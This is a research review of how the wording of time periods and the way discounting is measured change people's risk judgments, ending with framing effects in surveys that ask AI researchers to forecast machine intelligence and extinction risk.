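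The certain loss equaled the average loss from the gamble, so people could reasonably pay or refuse, depending on how cautious they were. But both groups faced the same gamble, so the difference between them is a framing effect. Part of it may come from bad arithmetic, if people who read "26% over 30 years" imagined a yearly risk above 1%. In a further experiment, some participants saw both figures, which removed the need for arithmetic. Their insurance purchases fell between those of the other two groups. However, the differences were only 2 or 3 points and were clear only when the researchers counted every choice as a separate observation.

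People err in both directions when they judge accumulated risk. In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge flood risk over an extended period and found two groups, one that severely underestimated the risk and one that moderately overestimated it. The average across both groups could therefore be fairly accurate even if almost nobody's own judgment was close to it. Telling people the accumulated risk improved both their judgments and their choices.

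### When the length of the window barely matters

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether people take full account of the time period when they judge a risk. If people do, then for the same yearly risk, a higher probability over a longer period should affect them no more than a lower probability over a shorter one. They should also worry much less about a 26% chance over 200 years than about a 26% chance over ten.

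In one experiment, participants read the flood risk for 1, 5, 10, 30 or 200 years. The yearly risk was always 1%, so the stated probability rose from 1% for one year to about 87% for 200 years. Each of the four longer periods increased insurance purchases by 14 to 17 points over the one-year figure, with no clear difference among them. Purchases in the five-year and ten-year groups also dipped right after the fifth and tenth rounds. Some people apparently thought they were safe once the stated period had passed without a flood.

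Another experiment, with 2,303 people, used the same probability for different periods. Participants were buying insurance for a single year, so the yearly risk was what mattered. A 26% chance over ten years is about 3% a year, while a 26% chance over 200 years is about 0.15% a year. Participants responded less to high probabilities when the period was 200 years, but for probabilities below 50%, they largely neglected the period and behaved much the same whether it was ten years or 200.

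People show the same neglect when they estimate the probability themselves. The best-known example comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the American intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that thousands of volunteers gave the team more than a million probability forecasts on over 500 political and economic events. At the end of each year, the team grouped the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they remained accurate two years in a row. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average.

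In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment from early 2012 about Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria. One random group of forecasters estimated the chance that the regime would fall within three months, and a separate random group estimated the chance for six months. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that the time window would make no difference. He expected people to replace the hard question with the easier one of whether the arguments for the regime's fall were stronger than those for its survival. That question has no time limit, so people would give the same answer for any window.

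Ordinary forecasters gave the regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six. These answers imply that if it survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Such a sudden drop in risk is hard to explain. If the risk had stayed constant, a 40% chance over three months would have meant a 64% chance over six.

Superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. If the risk were constant, 15% over three months would imply 28% over six, so they made most of the adjustment for the longer period. They may have stayed below 28% because they believed the danger would fade. Their forecasts were also closer to the outcome, since the regime survived both periods, but a single event is weak evidence of accuracy.

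The Syrian question is an extreme case. On the other questions the team tested this way, ordinary forecasters raised their estimates for longer windows, but by too little. It is also unclear why superforecasters were less prone to this error. Mellers and colleagues report that more accurate forecasters scored higher on tests of numeracy and intelligence, knew more about politics and revised their forecasts more often. Rounding superforecasters' estimates to the nearest 10% made them less accurate, so the small differences between their estimates were informative. Someone who thinks only in terms of "unlikely", "even" and "likely" may have no way to express the difference between three months and six.

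### Does distance make other wording matter more?

A distant date might also make people more sensitive to the rest of a question's wording. McElroy and Mascari (2007) proposed in *When Is It Going To Happen?* that distant events feel less relevant, so people think less carefully about them and are more easily influenced by how the options are worded. In a preliminary study, 40 students rated a disease outbreak as less relevant the further in the future it was.

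The researchers then gave 344 students Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, with the options worded as either lives saved or deaths. They varied whether the disease would arrive in a week, one year, three years or thirty years. The wording had no statistically significant effect when the disease was a week away, and the strongest effect at thirty years. But the effect at thirty years was not significantly larger than the effect at one week, which makes the pattern less convincing. McElroy and Mascari also call these results weak.

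In their last experiment, which had a clearer result, they asked 152 students to imagine choosing a cholesterol treatment for a parent, either in several hours or in several years. Whether the treatments were described in terms of success or failure made no difference when the choice was hours away, but a large difference when it was years away. In the printed wording, however, treatment succeeds for two-thirds of patients in one version and fails for two-thirds in the other. Unless that is a misprint, the two versions describe treatments with different success rates, so preferring a different option in each is not necessarily a mistake.

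People may well be easier to sway about more distant periods, but the evidence is thin. The idea fits the survey of older people in India, where the wording had a clear effect only at the ten-year horizon, perhaps because people were more uncertain about it. The same would apply to AI.

### From floods to AI

Most of these experiments asked students or other lay people about hazards with known rates. Known rates make errors easy to identify, because a 1% yearly flood risk has a correct 30-year equivalent. AI catastrophe has no known yearly rate, so an expert whose estimate barely rises over a longer period may have overlooked the length of the period or may expect most of the danger to come early.

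The experiments with daily and yearly figures apply only to some AI risks. Voice-cloning fraud happens often enough to be reported as cases per day or per year, and an expert might rate it as more serious after reading the yearly figure. Human extinction can happen only once, so it can't be reported this way.

The tendency to dismiss small probabilities could also affect judgments about AI risk. A 0.1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe sounds negligible, but if it stayed constant it would add up to almost 10% over a century. Experts who see the first figure might give the risk a lower priority than experts who see the second, even if they are good at arithmetic, because they might not think to do the calculation. Experience with a hazard may reduce the effect. When Chaudhry and colleagues repeated their experiment with people from flood-prone American counties, the 30-year figure raised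 insurance purchases by only 6 percentage points. But 72% of the comparison group was already buying insurance, which left fewer people to persuade.

The most direct concern for surveys that ask AI experts for probabilities is that the experts may neglect the length of the time period. The superforecasters show that people can largely avoid this mistake, at least on questions about the next few months. They had answered many such questions and learned how accurate their answers were. An AI researcher who estimates the risk by 2100 may know far more about the subject, but has had no comparable practice in adjusting probabilities for different time periods.

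## How much less people weigh harms that come later

Two experts may agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is in each decade of this century but disagree about how much a catastrophe in 2090 matters compared with one next year. One expert may discount later harms more than the other, which isn't necessarily a distortion. But how much people discount also depends heavily on how a question expresses time, and that dependence is much harder to defend.

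### Two formulas for the weight of a later harm

The usual formula in economics is exponential discounting. If r is the yearly discount rate, a harm t years from now has this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + r)^t

At an annual discount rate of 3%, 1,000 deaths in 50 years count the same as about 228 deaths today (1,000 / 1.03^50, where 1.03^50 is about 4.38). If the deaths are 100 years away, they count the same as about 52.

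The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the model behind this formula in 1937. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), he did not claim that people follow the model or that they should. Other economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

People's choices often fit hyperbolic discounting better:

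weight = 1 / (1 + kt)

Here k sets how steeply the weight falls. The weight drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so a one-year delay matters much more if it starts today than if it starts in 50 years.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse the ranking of two harms as they get closer. Suppose a government can prevent either 100 deaths on some future date or 200 deaths ten years after that, and that k is 0.25. Twenty years before the first date, the 100 deaths have a weight of 100 / (1 + 0.25 × 20), or about 17, and the 200 deaths have a weight of 200 / (1 + 0.25 × 30), or about 24, so the government plans to prevent the 200 deaths. Six years before the first date, both options have a weight of 40. When the date arrives, the 100 deaths have a weight of 100 and the 200 deaths have a weight of about 57, so the government prevents the 100 deaths instead, even though it has learned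 nothing new about either harm.

Exponential discounting never causes such a reversal, because a ten-year gap always reduces the weight by the same factor. At 3%, the 200 later deaths count for about 1.5 times as much as the 100 earlier ones, however far away both are.

Both formulas give the same weight to all harms on the same date, so discounting cannot change the order of two equally distant risks. At 3% a year, a harm ten years away keeps 74% of its weight, so a modest discount rate could explain only a small part of any difference between experts' rankings of AI risks at two years and at ten.

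### Why a later harm might deserve less weight

Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, and "time preference" for wanting well-being sooner just because it is sooner. People who give a distant AI catastrophe less weight may have a time preference, or they may think that the catastrophe will never come or that later generations will handle it better.

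Pure time preference means that the same suffering matters less just because it happens later. This is a moral view, so no fact about AI could disprove it. Many people reject it, including some economists who shaped the theory of discounting.

Uncertainty about whether a harm will occur can look like time preference. A person might care equally about all generations but think that each year brings a 2% chance of something removing the threat for good. The chance that the threat survives for 50 years is then 0.98^50, or about 36%. This person will give a harm 50 years away about 36% of the weight of one that is sure to happen, as would someone who has no such doubts but discounts future harms by about 2% a year.

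An experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, described by Frederick and colleagues, suggests that much apparent impatience comes from uncertainty. When people chose between 100 Dutch florins immediately and 110 florins in a month, 82% took the immediate money. When both options had only a 50% chance of paying out, 39% chose the immediate one. If people had preferred the immediate payment only because it came sooner, making both payments uncertain should not have changed their choices so much.

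The belief that later people will handle a problem better can mean several things. If they will prevent the harm, it is less likely, and if they will limit the damage, it is smaller. If they will only find cheaper ways to prevent it, that may be a reason to delay spending, but not to think the harm matters less.

An expert's beliefs about uncertainty and future solutions may be reasonable, though they can be wrong, but the expert might count them twice. An expert who gives an AI catastrophe in the 2080s a 5% chance has already allowed for the possibility that someone solves the problem first. If the expert then gives the catastrophe less weight because it "may never happen", they subtract the same uncertainty again.

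In *Valuing future life and future lives*, Frederick (2006) distinguishes discounting one's own later well-being from discounting that of other people who will be alive then. A person can prefer a meal today to one next month without thinking that a stranger's life in 2100 matters less than a stranger's life now.

### Discount rates that depend on the question

Frederick and colleagues collected dozens of estimates of people's discount rates, which ranged from −6% a year to infinity and had not converged as research progressed. If people had a settled discount rate, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. Studies of what American households paid for efficient appliances implied a rate of 17% to 20% for air conditioners but 243% for electric water heaters. Some of these buyers may not have known how much electricity they would save, so even real purchases don't measure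 attitudes to time alone.

The discount rate implied by people's answers can depend on whether they name a future amount or a present one. When people named the amount in 30 years that would be as good as $100 today, the median was $10,000, which implies a rate of almost 17% a year. When people named the amount today that would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, which implies about 2% a year.

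How much people discount a later reward also depends on whether its timing is given as a date or as a delay. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) asked 90 students at the London School of Economics to choose between smaller, sooner sums of money and larger, later ones. In one question, some students chose between £370 on September 26, 2003 and £450 on June 25, 2004. Others saw almost the same times written as "4 months" and "13 months", or as "17 weeks" and "56 weeks". On average, students chose the larger, later sum 59% of the time when they saw dates, 27% when they saw months and 19% when they saw weeks.

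The effect also appeared in an experiment with real money, in which two of the 60 participants would receive one of their choices. The larger sum was far more popular when participants saw dates (65%) than when they saw delays (22%). A third group of students, who saw both the date and the delay, chose much as if they had seen only the delay.

Read and colleagues also found that people discounted less steeply as the interval moved further into the future, as the hyperbolic formula predicts, but only when the wording gave delays rather than dates. So the tendency to change one's mind as an event approaches may depend partly on whether people think about how long they have to wait.

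Read and colleagues considered several explanations, none of which accounted for all the results. Dates may draw attention to the reward and away from the wait, or people may underestimate the time between two dates. Two dates may also look more alike than two delays. For example, August 2003 and September 2004 seem close, while 16 months is more than five times as long as 3 months.

A small test suggests that the effect extends from valuations to estimates of fact. On December 8, the researchers told students at MIT that a 12-week-old baby boy weighed 13 pounds and asked them to guess his future weight. The average guess was 29.3 pounds for "when he is 36 weeks old" and 24.7 pounds for "on May 5". The expected weight was about 21 pounds. The baby would turn 36 weeks old about 20 days after May 5, but at the growth rate implied by the higher guess, he would gain only about 2 pounds in that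 time, less than half of the difference. If experts judge AI in the same way, they might expect more to happen "in the next 24 years" than "by the end of 2050". This is only a possibility, because the baby test involved about 60 people and a much shorter interval.

### Weak and unstable attention to time

In the experiments on flood insurance and the Syrian regime, people took too little account of a period's length when they judged probabilities. Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, found something similar in how people value later rewards. They used a formula that separates impatience from sensitivity to time:

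weight = exp(−(at)^b)

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The parameter a measures impatience, and b measures how strongly the weight responds to a longer delay. When b is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting. As b approaches 0, people distinguish between now and later but treat all later times almost alike.

Suppose a one-month delay reduces the value of a prize by 10%. At a constant rate, a ten-month delay would reduce it by 65%, but if b is 0.35, the reduction is only about 21%.

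In four experiments, the researchers tried to change how much attention people paid to time. In the first, 309 people said what immediate sum would be as good as an $80 prize delayed by between one day and one year. Some considered only one of the five delays, and others considered all of them. The other experiments used restaurant vouchers or gift certificates.

| What differed between the groups | b with less attention to time | b with more attention to time |
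|---|---:|---:|
| Judging one delay or all five | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Having one minute or unlimited time | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| No special instruction, or an instruction to treat arrival times consistently | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Reading the delay in words or seeing it as a row of marks | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Every figure is well below 1, and simple differences in presentation changed all of them. Similar instructions and visual aids for the amount of money had no significant effect on how people valued money. Ebert and Prelec conclude that people consider money by default but can easily overlook time, even when time influences their choices most.

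When people paid more attention to time, they discounted the near future less and the far future more. Experts who thought harder about dates might therefore care less about harms in 2100.

A low b is not always a mistake. Ebert and Prelec acknowledge that someone who believes all generations matter equally should not respond to delay at all. But people can hardly be expressing a considered moral view if they do discount and their rate depends on whether they had one minute or six to answer. The experiments covered delays of at most 18 months and involved pleasant rewards for students, so the figures don't carry over to catastrophes decades away.

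### Lives saved in the future

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked about something closer to AI risk. In surveys of about 3,000 American households, they asked people to choose between two pollution programs of equal cost. One would save 100 lives now, and the other would save more, such as 200, in 25 years. They varied the numbers and dates to estimate how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life saved today.

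| Years until the lives are saved | Lives equal to one saved today | Lives implied by the 25-year answer at a constant rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 11 | 36 |
| 100 | 44 | 1,296 |

Nearly half of respondents (47%) preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 in a century. The median yearly rate at which respondents discounted lives saved later was about 17% over five years but less than 4% over a hundred. About a tenth of respondents chose the later program even when it would save fewer people.

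The reasons people gave show that these rates are hard to interpret. In a poll around Washington, D.C., Cropper and colleagues asked respondents who always chose to save lives now to explain why. About 32% said that one should live day by day, which comes close to pure time preference. Another 31% said that technological progress would help save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. The researchers point out that those who mentioned technology may not have been answering the intended question, which was about the value of the lives, not the cost of saving them.

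In 2003 Shane Frederick, who also worked on the date and delay experiments, tested whether the steep discounting came from how the question was asked. He gave 401 people different versions of a survey about present and future lives. Their answers varied widely between versions, and many versions produced no preference for the present generation. Frederick argued that some ways of asking bring considerations such as uncertainty to mind, while others suppress them.

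His result is a good reason not to conclude that the public values a life in a century at one forty-fourth of a life today. Cropper and colleagues measured choices between programs, and people can prefer a program for reasons other than how much they value the people it saves. A survey that asks AI experts which risks deserve funding would have the same problem. An expert who favors funding work on present harms may think that future people matter less, or may only think that a project with results in fifty years is likely to fail.

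### How experts discount

In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed economists and other academics who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked what "social discount rate" governments should use for the costs and benefits of projects affecting several generations, and separately asked for the rate of pure time preference. Of the 627 people they contacted, 185 gave numerical answers.

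The experts recommended social discount rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%, but 92% of them were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Even the difference between 1% and 3% matters a lot over a century. At 1%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as $370 today, and at 3% it counts as $52.

A social discount rate includes more than impatience. A simple version of the theory, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, calculates it as

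social discount rate = δ + ηg

where δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The median answers were 0.5% for δ, 1 for η and 1.6% for g, which add up to 2.1%. Most of that comes from the expectation that future people will be richer and will miss a lost dollar less. This is a sensible reason to discount financial damage, but it doesn't make a future death less bad for the person who dies.

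Most of the experts did not follow this formula when they recommended a rate, and many wrote comments explaining what it leaves out. Those who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than the others. Respondents in the Washington poll gave uncertainty as a reason to favor the present, but economists often have in mind uncertainty about growth, which is a reason to set more aside for future people because they might turn out to be poor.

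For deaths and suffering, pure time preference is the more relevant number. The most common answer was zero, which was also the position of Ramsey and several other famous economists. Although 38% of the experts gave a rate of 0.1% or less, the mean was 1.1% and the highest answer was 8%. The table shows how much 1,000 future deaths would count today at these rates.

| Rate of pure time preference | Deaths in 10 years | Deaths in 50 years | Deaths in 100 years |
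|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% (commonest answer) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% (median) | 951 | 779 | 607 |
| 1.1% (mean) | 896 | 579 | 335 |
| 8% (highest answer) | 463 | 21 | less than 1 |

Drupp and colleagues therefore reject the claim in a 2014 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that experts broadly agree on a rate at or near zero. Specialists who know the arguments well still disagree about whether a harm should count for less just because it comes later, so it is hard to call every positive rate a bias.

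Philosophers have as much claim to expertise on this question as economists. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), by Frikk Nesje, Ben Groom and colleagues, reports strong support among philosophers for a social discount rate of 2%, which economists also favor. The group had only 29 participants, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. Despite the shared figure, there were important disagreements about how to take account of the ethics of helping later generations. Experts can favor the same rate either because they care less about future people or only because they expect those people to be richer.

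None of these studies measured how AI experts weigh later harms. Unlike economists who publish on discounting, most AI researchers have not spent years thinking about the question, so the economists' median may be a poor guide to what AI researchers would say. To measure AI researchers' pure time preference, a survey would have to describe the same harm at different dates, state that it will certainly happen unless someone acts now, and hold the cost of acting constant. Otherwise, experts who give harms in 2100 a lower priority might care less about them, consider them unlikely, or expect someone else to deal with them.

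## Randomized question wording in surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asked thousands of AI researchers questions about time and randomly chose which wording each person saw. This makes it the most direct evidence on whether the way a question expresses time changes AI experts' answers. The studies of discounting did not measure how AI researchers think about time.

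### How ESPAI collects and combines answers

AI Impacts and colleagues have published three rounds of the survey. The respondents were 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in the 2016 round, and 738 such researchers in 2022. For the October 2023 round, the team invited authors from six venues and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. That round's results appeared in a journal in October 2025. There does not seem to be a newer round, so the latest results reflect what researchers thought before much of the recent progress in AI.

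Every question about when AI would reach a milestone had two versions. In the fixed-years framing, respondents saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone within each. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years within which AI would have each chance of reaching the milestone. Grace and colleagues used one framing throughout for each respondent. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the longest period was 40 years instead of 50. This was a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the rounds stayed comparable.

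Three points are not a complete forecast, so the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers. They used a gamma curve, which starts at zero probability today and climbs towards 100%. Two parameters determine how soon and how steeply it climbs, and the researchers chose the values that brought the curve as close as possible to the three answers. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents in each future year T:

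P(T) for the group = [P₁(T) + P₂(T) + … + Pₙ(T)] / n

The group's 50% point is the year in which this average reaches one half. With both framings combined, that year was 2047, which was 24 years away. Separately, the fixed-probabilities framing gave 17 years and the fixed-years framing gave 34.

Some answers were left out because their probabilities fell as the period got longer. About 200 respondents, or 7%, made this error at least once, though it affected only about 3% of the answers. It is a surprisingly basic error for AI researchers, who are used to working with probabilities.

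### Two forecasts of the same milestone

The fitted curves hide what people wrote. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, lists the raw answers. These are the medians for HLMI in 2023:

| Fixed years: period shown | Median probability given | Fixed probabilities: probability shown | Median years given |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
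| 10 years | 10% | 10% | 5 years |
| 20 years | 30% | 50% | 20 years |
| 40 years | 50% | 90% | 50 years |

Half of the respondents in the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while half of the fixed-years group gave it a 30% chance or less. The fixed-years group also put a 10% chance of HLMI at 10 years instead of 5, and a 50% chance at 40 years instead of 20.

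The combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, the year ChatGPT and its rivals became widely known. The gap between the two framings was larger, at 17 years. Someone who compared a fixed-years survey from one year with a fixed-probabilities survey from the next could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in expert opinion.

Individual researchers disagreed with each other even more than the two groups did. For the 20-year question, the middle 70% of answers in the fixed-years group ranged from 4% to 75%. A large sample averages out much of that disagreement, but it doesn't average out a wording effect, which shifts everyone's answers in the same direction.

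Both groups took the length of the period into account. If the yearly chance of HLMI were constant, a 10% chance within 10 years would imply 19% within 20 years and 34% within 40. The fixed-years group gave 30% and 50% for those periods. The fixed-probabilities group's answers also rose faster than a constant yearly chance would imply. Both groups therefore expected HLMI to become more likely each year, at least for some time, but they disagreed about when it would arrive.

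The effect also appeared in estimates of when machines could do an ordinary job, that of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years group, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents expected a 50% chance by that year or earlier.

A separate team found the same pattern in 2019. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed 289 researchers' forecasts of when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. They report that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter, after controlling for respondents' backgrounds and views. That figure seems to be a mistake. Their model predicts the logarithm of the number of years, with a coefficient of −0.570 for the framing. Since exp(−0.570) is about 0.57, timelines were 57% as long, or 43%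 shorter. The margin of error runs from about 17% to 61% shorter. Zhang and colleagues also caution that none of their results would remain significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. Alone, this result would be weak evidence, but it agrees with the three ESPAI rounds.

However, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between the two framings in people's median forecasts, which were estimated by fitting curves to their answers (p = 0.88). The survey, conducted in May 2024, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would exist that has experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. It also assigned the framings at random.

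The researchers' raw answers suggest that wording still had some effect. The fixed-years group gave a median of 70% for 2100, while the other group's median year for a 90% chance was also 2100. That difference is in the usual direction, but in the near term it was, if anything, reversed. The fixed-years group gave 25% by 2034, while a straight line between the other group's medians of 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050 gives only 18% by 2034.

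This survey used calendar years, while ESPAI used numbers of years from now. The difference might matter, because switching between dates and delays changed many people's choices in Read and colleagues' experiments on discounting. But those experiments were on a very different topic, and nobody has tested the two formats against each other on the same AI question.

### Every task and every occupation

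ESPAI respondents have always placed the full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than HLMI:

| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

If HLMI implies FAOL, then FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any date. Respondents rated it less likely under both framings. The fixed-years group gave a median probability of 30% for HLMI within 20 years and 2% for FAOL. The fixed-probabilities group gave 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for a 50% chance of FAOL.

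Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought that jobs included physical work but tasks did not. Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace their workers, even though the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

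Respondents were also prepared differently for the two questions. Before estimating when FAOL would arrive, they estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. This made them look for the hardest case. The HLMI question did not, and "every task" is easy to read as "tasks in general". These differences seem a more likely cause of the 69-year gap than the clause about scientific disruption, unless many researchers expect science to stall for decades.

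If concrete examples caused the gap, the gap conflicts with one prediction from construal-level theory. Wakslak and Trope reported that people who think concretely give events higher probabilities, but respondents who worked through particular jobs gave full automation a lower probability.

The gap matters for questions about risk because it changes when the danger seems likely to arrive. Readers who know only the HLMI date may think that the most serious risks will arrive before 2050, while those who know only the FAOL date may not expect them until the next century. In practice, most readers hear about HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

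He recommends treating the two questions as different wordings of one question and combining them with equal weight. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A combined figure prevents people from picking whichever date suits them. But if respondents understood the two questions differently, the combined figure doesn't correspond to any event they were forecasting.

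### How much the averaging matters

Different ways of combining the same answers can also change how fast a group's probability seems to rise over time. Suppose one expert is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2040 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2100. The average of their probabilities that HLMI has arrived is zero until 2040, 50% from 2040 to 2100, and 100% after that. A group's average may therefore barely rise between two horizons because its members disagree about timing, rather than because they ignore the horizon.

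The FAOL results were similar. In the individual curves for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near 100%. With the published method, the average reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843.

The main alternative is to take the median probability in each year, which gives people with extreme views less influence. Compared with the average, the median starts lower and ends higher, so the group appears more certain about the timing. Adamczewski's combined forecast uses the median, which is partly why it climbs from 20% to 80% in only 55 years. He says he has very little confidence that the median is better. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or dates.

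The kind of curve matters much less. A gamma curve can pass exactly through two of a person's three answers, but usually not all three, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer, the group forecast hardly changed.

The method of combining answers affects comparisons of short and long horizons more than it affects the 50% date. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same 50% year for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from averages and medians, but the median-based curve was steeper. Readers comparing the probability of HLMI by 2030 with that by 2100 should therefore check which method the researchers used.

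### Extinction with and without a time limit

The 2023 round also tested the effect of adding a time limit to a question about risk. Each respondent saw one of three versions. The basic version asked how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The second added "within the next 100 years". The third had no time limit but named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

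| Version | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |

(One sentence in the paper has "greater than 10%" for the last column, but the abstract and the chart have 10% or more.)

Extinction within 100 years is also extinction at some time, so the version with the 100-year limit should get lower answers. It did, but the difference is small. Judging by the spread of the answers, the true difference in means could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 4 percentage points. The difference in the share of respondents who answered 10% or more is clearer, at 6 points with a margin of error of about 5.

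A small difference is coherent if respondents think nearly all the danger will come in the next 100 years. The two means imply a chance of about 2% that AI destroys or disempowers humanity after that, if it has not done so by then. This is quite reasonable given the HLMI forecasts, which by the published method put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2110 at 80%. If catastrophe could happen only after HLMI, and came soon after it, a 100-year limit would remove up to about a fifth of the risk and lower the mean from 16% to about 13%. The observed mean of 14.4% is close to that.

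The FAOL forecasts suggest a much larger difference. They give full automation only a little over a 50% chance of happening within 100 years. If catastrophe could happen only after full automation, the 100-year limit should have cut the risk by nearly half, to around 8%. Whether the extinction answers look coherent therefore depends on which of the two timelines respondents had in mind, and ESPAI did not include a question about that.

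Insensitivity to the time limit would produce much the same result. Someone who reads the question as "Is AI an extinction risk?" and answers with a general level of worry will write 5% or 10% with or without a limit. The medians for the two wordings were identical. In the Syrian experiment described earlier, ordinary forecasters hardly changed their answers when the period doubled, and researchers could detect the error because a sudden end to the danger was implausible. A 100-year limit is too long for that kind of test. Asking a random group about the next 10 years would have been much more informative, because an average near 14% would be hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of HLMI only by 2047.

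The answers to the version about losing control show a clearer mistake. Extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the mean was about 3 points higher, a difference too large to attribute to chance, and the median was twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same pattern in smaller samples. Naming a cause raised the answers by more than the 100-year limit lowered them, probably because it made the danger easier to imagine.

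The form of the answer had an even larger effect. All respondents also divided 100% among five long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the direct question about extinction, even though the worst category covers more than extinction and respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist. Both features should raise the probability given to the worst category, unless respondents think that AI short of HLMI is just as dangerous. People may assign a lower probability to a disaster when they have to take the percentage points from other outcomes.

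The time limit has a minor effect compared with these differences. This effect isn't evidence that a century-long horizon makes AI researchers exaggerate the risk of extinction, and it doesn't show that they paid attention to the limit.

### Two and thirty years after HLMI

On other questions, respondents gave very different answers for different periods. ESPAI respondents estimated how likely it was that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster 2 years and 30 years after HLMI. The medians were 20% for 2 years and 80% for 30 years in every round. For AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions, the 2023 medians were 10% after 2 years and 60% after 30.

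These increases are large, but smaller than a constant yearly chance would produce. A 20% chance over 2 years would grow to about 96% over 30, and a 10% chance to about 79%. Respondents may think that if explosive progress doesn't come soon after HLMI, there is probably some obstacle to it. That would be a coherent reason to give later years a lower chance.

The number of answers was almost the same for both periods (298 and 297 in one case), so the same people probably answered both. Someone who sees "2 years" and "30 years" together will almost certainly notice that the period matters, and would look foolish giving the same answer twice. In the extinction experiment, each person saw only one version. The 2-year and 30-year periods also differed by a factor of 15, and the questions were about the consequences of a technology that respondents were told to take for granted. AI researchers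 can clearly adjust for a longer period when they notice it, but these answers don't show whether they would have done so without the comparison.

### Possible causes of the framing effect

Nobody has established why the fixed-years framing leads to later forecasts. One possibility is that people start with a low number and do not raise it far enough. Respondents give a probability in the fixed-years framing, where too low an answer makes HLMI seem further away, but a number of years in the fixed-probabilities framing, where too low an answer makes it seem closer. This habit would produce the observed gap, and it would mean that researchers' actual beliefs lie somewhere between the two sets of answers.

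The years shown in the question may also influence people's answers. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years might assume that these are the sensible dates to consider and spread their probabilities across them. The 2019 survey provides a hint of this by accident. For specific milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, the 2016 survey asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, but Zhang and colleagues asked about 1, 5 and 10 in 2019. Forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones moved closer, and the forecast for the bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034.

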